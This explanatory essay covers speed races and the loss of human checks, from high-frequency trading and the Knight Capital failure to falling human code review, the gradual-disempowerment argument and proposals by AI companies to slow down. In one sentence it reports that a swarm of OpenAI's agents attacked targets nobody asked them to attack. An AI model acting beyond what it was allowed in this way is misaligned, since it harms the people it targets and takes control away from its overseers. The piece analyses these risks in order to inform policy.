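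Ordinary market records omit failed orders, so they include the winner's trade without showing who lost the race, or even that there was one. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including those for failed orders. The table gives their main results for the FTSE 100, the hundred largest British companies on the exchange.

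| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average share | 537 |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Proportion of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Proportion of races won by the top six firms | 82% |

A person who needs a fifth of a second to react is at least 20,000 times too slow to win a race between trading machines. Luck partly determines which machine wins. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reaches the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but the exchange's computers happen to process it first.

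Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The figure is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in London to many other exchanges. Investors pay for the races indirectly, because traders who risk losing money on out-of-date offers charge everyone about half a penny more on every £100 of trading.

### When the fast program is wrong

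According to a later reconstruction by staff of the two American market regulators, a fund company started a program on 6 May 2010 to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It used volume as a heuristic, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

That afternoon, fast traders bought contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

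The causes of this "flash crash" remain in dispute. The exchange that handled the futures denied that the selling program was to blame, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 is easier to explain. Knight, one of the largest traders of American shares, had new software ready for that morning, but a technician had copied it to only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once started an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, that server kept sending out more orders because it no longer registered that it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million.

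People had time to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When the staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to make the same mistake. The staff needed a plan for switching everything off more than faster reactions.

### Why fast trading continued

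Knight's loss was about a twelfth of the yearly prize that Aquilina and colleagues estimate. Other firms did not share the loss and could still win that prize. A group of investors rescued Knight within days, and a high-speed trading firm merged with it the following year. Competition therefore hurt the firm that made the mistake without ending its way of trading.

A firm can even profit, on average, from risking such a disaster. Suppose skipping some tests earns it an extra $10 million a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of losing $460 million. The average loss is $4.6 million a year, less than half the gain. About 90% of the firms that skip the tests will get through ten years without a disaster, and during that time they will look better run than their careful rivals. If others bear part of the loss, as they did in the flash crash, the firm has even less reason to test.

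In a letter to an American regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that the way exchanges work encourages firms to make their programs faster and less robust. If a few millionths of a second decide a race, a firm loses when its program runs a check that takes longer than that.

### Rules that change who wins

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions:

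1. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders.
2. At the end of the interval, it finds the price at which supply meets demand.
3. Everyone who trades in that auction does so at this one price.
4. Orders that find no match wait for the next auction unless their owners withdraw them.

If a share offered at £10.00 is now worth £10.05, the seller has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If the seller is too slow, the buyers can't win by arriving first, so they have to outbid each other until the price is close to £10.05, and the seller loses almost nothing. An advantage of 10 microseconds helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. A firm can therefore spend a few milliseconds checking an order.

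Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, but there has been little chance to test this prediction. Some European markets have offered short auctions alongside continuous trading since 2015, but the auctions handle only a small share of trading. Taiwan's stock exchange instead replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading in 2020. Many exchanges also sell fast connections and data, so they have little reason to end the races.

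A second kind of rule imposes a short delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable:

1. News changes a share's price on other exchanges.
2. A fast trader sends IEX an order to buy at the old price, which takes an extra 350 millionths of a second to get through the cable.
3. IEX receives the new prices from other exchanges without this delay.
4. It updates the offers that traders have asked it to keep in line with the market.
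5. The fast trader's order arrives and finds no old price to exploit.

Ordinary offers get no such protection, because their owners' cancellations have to go through the same cable. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha tried a delay of one to three milliseconds that applied to orders that would trade immediately but not to many new offers.

Researchers disagree about the result. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that traders who posted offers on Alpha benefited, but that trading became more expensive in the Canadian market as a whole. In a Bank of Canada working paper, Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that overall costs had changed. A delay on one exchange may move the races, and the losses, to the others.

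Trading halts are the only one of these rules that gives people time to think. American exchanges introduced halts for individual shares after the flash crash, and the current version works like this:

1. The exchange takes a share's average price over the last five minutes.
2. It forbids trades too far from that average, with a limit of 5% for most large companies.
3. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.
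4. Trading starts again with an auction.

The flash crash is the most striking evidence for halts. At the worst moment, an automatic rule stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover as soon as trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such rule and kept falling. But this is a single case, and five seconds is hardly enough time for anyone to work out what is happening.

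Halts can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds, and it was hard to price a fund while some of the shares it owned were not trading. In March 2020, a separate rule stopped the whole American stock market for 15 minutes on each of four days. On three of those days, the market closed below its level at the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because the news about the pandemic was bad and halts are meant to prevent panic, not falling prices.

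### More code than people can read

In software, people still do some of the checking. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits the change to colleagues, who can comment before approving it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there over 28 months.

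By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The typical change also became longer. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

The proportion of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the proportion that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 changes the company used to make:

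| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No other person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody else looked at rose ninefold. Automatic AI reviewers now covered about 84% of all changes.

The share of changes the company accepted slipped from 91% to 85%, but the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. If human review had been preventing many obvious failures and nothing had replaced it, developers would probably have undone more changes soon afterwards. He and colleagues treat the fact that this did not happen as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

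It is much weaker evidence that people can stop reviewing. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may have kept reading the riskiest changes. A program can also contain a security hole for years without anyone undoing the change that caused it. Knight's old function did no harm until someone reused its switch. Reviewing also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, which they need to know when something breaks. He and colleagues did not measure security holes, service failures or how easy the code would be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

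The trend extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the rate dropped below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell less, from around 50% in early 2024 to 40%, so these developers were already reviewing less before such agents were common.

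*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects and found that most changes written by a person with an AI closed without an explicit review. When people did not own the code they were changing, their changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. Ideally their changes would get more scrutiny, since they probably know the code less well.

Reviewers can use AI too. In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. But the survey and interviews do not support the idea that reviewing with AI removes the extra work AI creates.

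### Removing people one step at a time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society in a similar way, without any AI system seizing power or any single breakthrough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at one task after another.
2. Companies and governments that rely on them gain an advantage, so others have to follow or fall behind.
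3. The economy, the state and culture come to need fewer people to work, fight, pay taxes and create.
4. These institutions have served people partly because they needed them, so they now have less reason to.
5. People find it harder to correct this, because they have less money, knowledge and bargaining power to do it with.

Speed makes the second step stronger. Suppose a bank decides on loans in ten stages. An AI completes seven of them in a minute each, but the other three take an hour each because a person has to approve the result. The table shows what the bank gains by removing these approvals one at a time.

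| People in the process | Time per loan | Gain from removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 187 minutes | 1.5 times faster |
| 2 | 128 minutes | 1.9 times faster |
| 1 | 69 minutes | 6.9 times faster |
| 0 | 10 minutes | none |

Removing the first person barely changes the bank's position, but removing the last one makes it almost seven times as fast. If customers go to whichever bank answers first, the pressure to remove someone is greatest when only one person is left to object.

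One objection is that people can give up a task without giving up control. Carlsmith's example is parents who hire a guard for their child. Financial markets are another example. Machines replaced traders on the floor, but investors still own the shares, and regulators could still halt trading. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that regulators were outside the competition and had power over everyone in it. They fear that AI will make governments, too, less dependent on citizens, leaving nobody outside the competition to act on people's behalf.

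*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios for sharing the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment or a string of failures could lead voters to restrict AI while they still can, or could disrupt the economy that pays for its development. Such scenarios therefore require the harm at each step to stay small enough that nobody stops the process. Trading halts for individual shares were introduced only after a crash that everybody noticed, whereas the decline in code review drew no such attention.

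### Can the competitors slow down together?

AI companies face this problem themselves, since each fears falling behind if it stops to check its work. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. The signatories warned that automated AI research could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not call for a slowdown itself.

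In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety. In his view, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

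He proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Slowing down together is harder. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a joint pause. Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

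On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for a law and describes what Anthropic has done on its own. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continues, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it will make up for some of the delay.

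Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model and letting anyone use it to research the capabilities of the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If a model needs 180 days to help build its successor, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If automation cuts the 180 days to 10, the same wait makes the cycle seven times as long. However fast the models work, if each one builds the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. As with the interval in a batch auction, small gains in speed bring little advantage under such a wait. But the wait works only if every competitor has to observe it, and so far Anthropic is doing so voluntarily.

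Some critics think Anthropic is part of the problem. Amodei claims that a leading company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, responds that to lead, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, which pushes the others to do the same. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar's response to the essay, that blog posts are nice but laws are better. He and Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill in Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

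Others worry that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the lead would shrink less than people expect, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. Like the imitators in Conlisk's model, they would have less to copy if the leaders released new models later. Limits on computing power would shrink the American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it. We can't tell from these estimates how Chinese companies would respond once they had less to copy and more reason to do their own research.

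The White House and the largest American AI companies have begun to set deadlines under a voluntary accord from September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures could make it easier to check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but they do not limit how fast it may develop its models.
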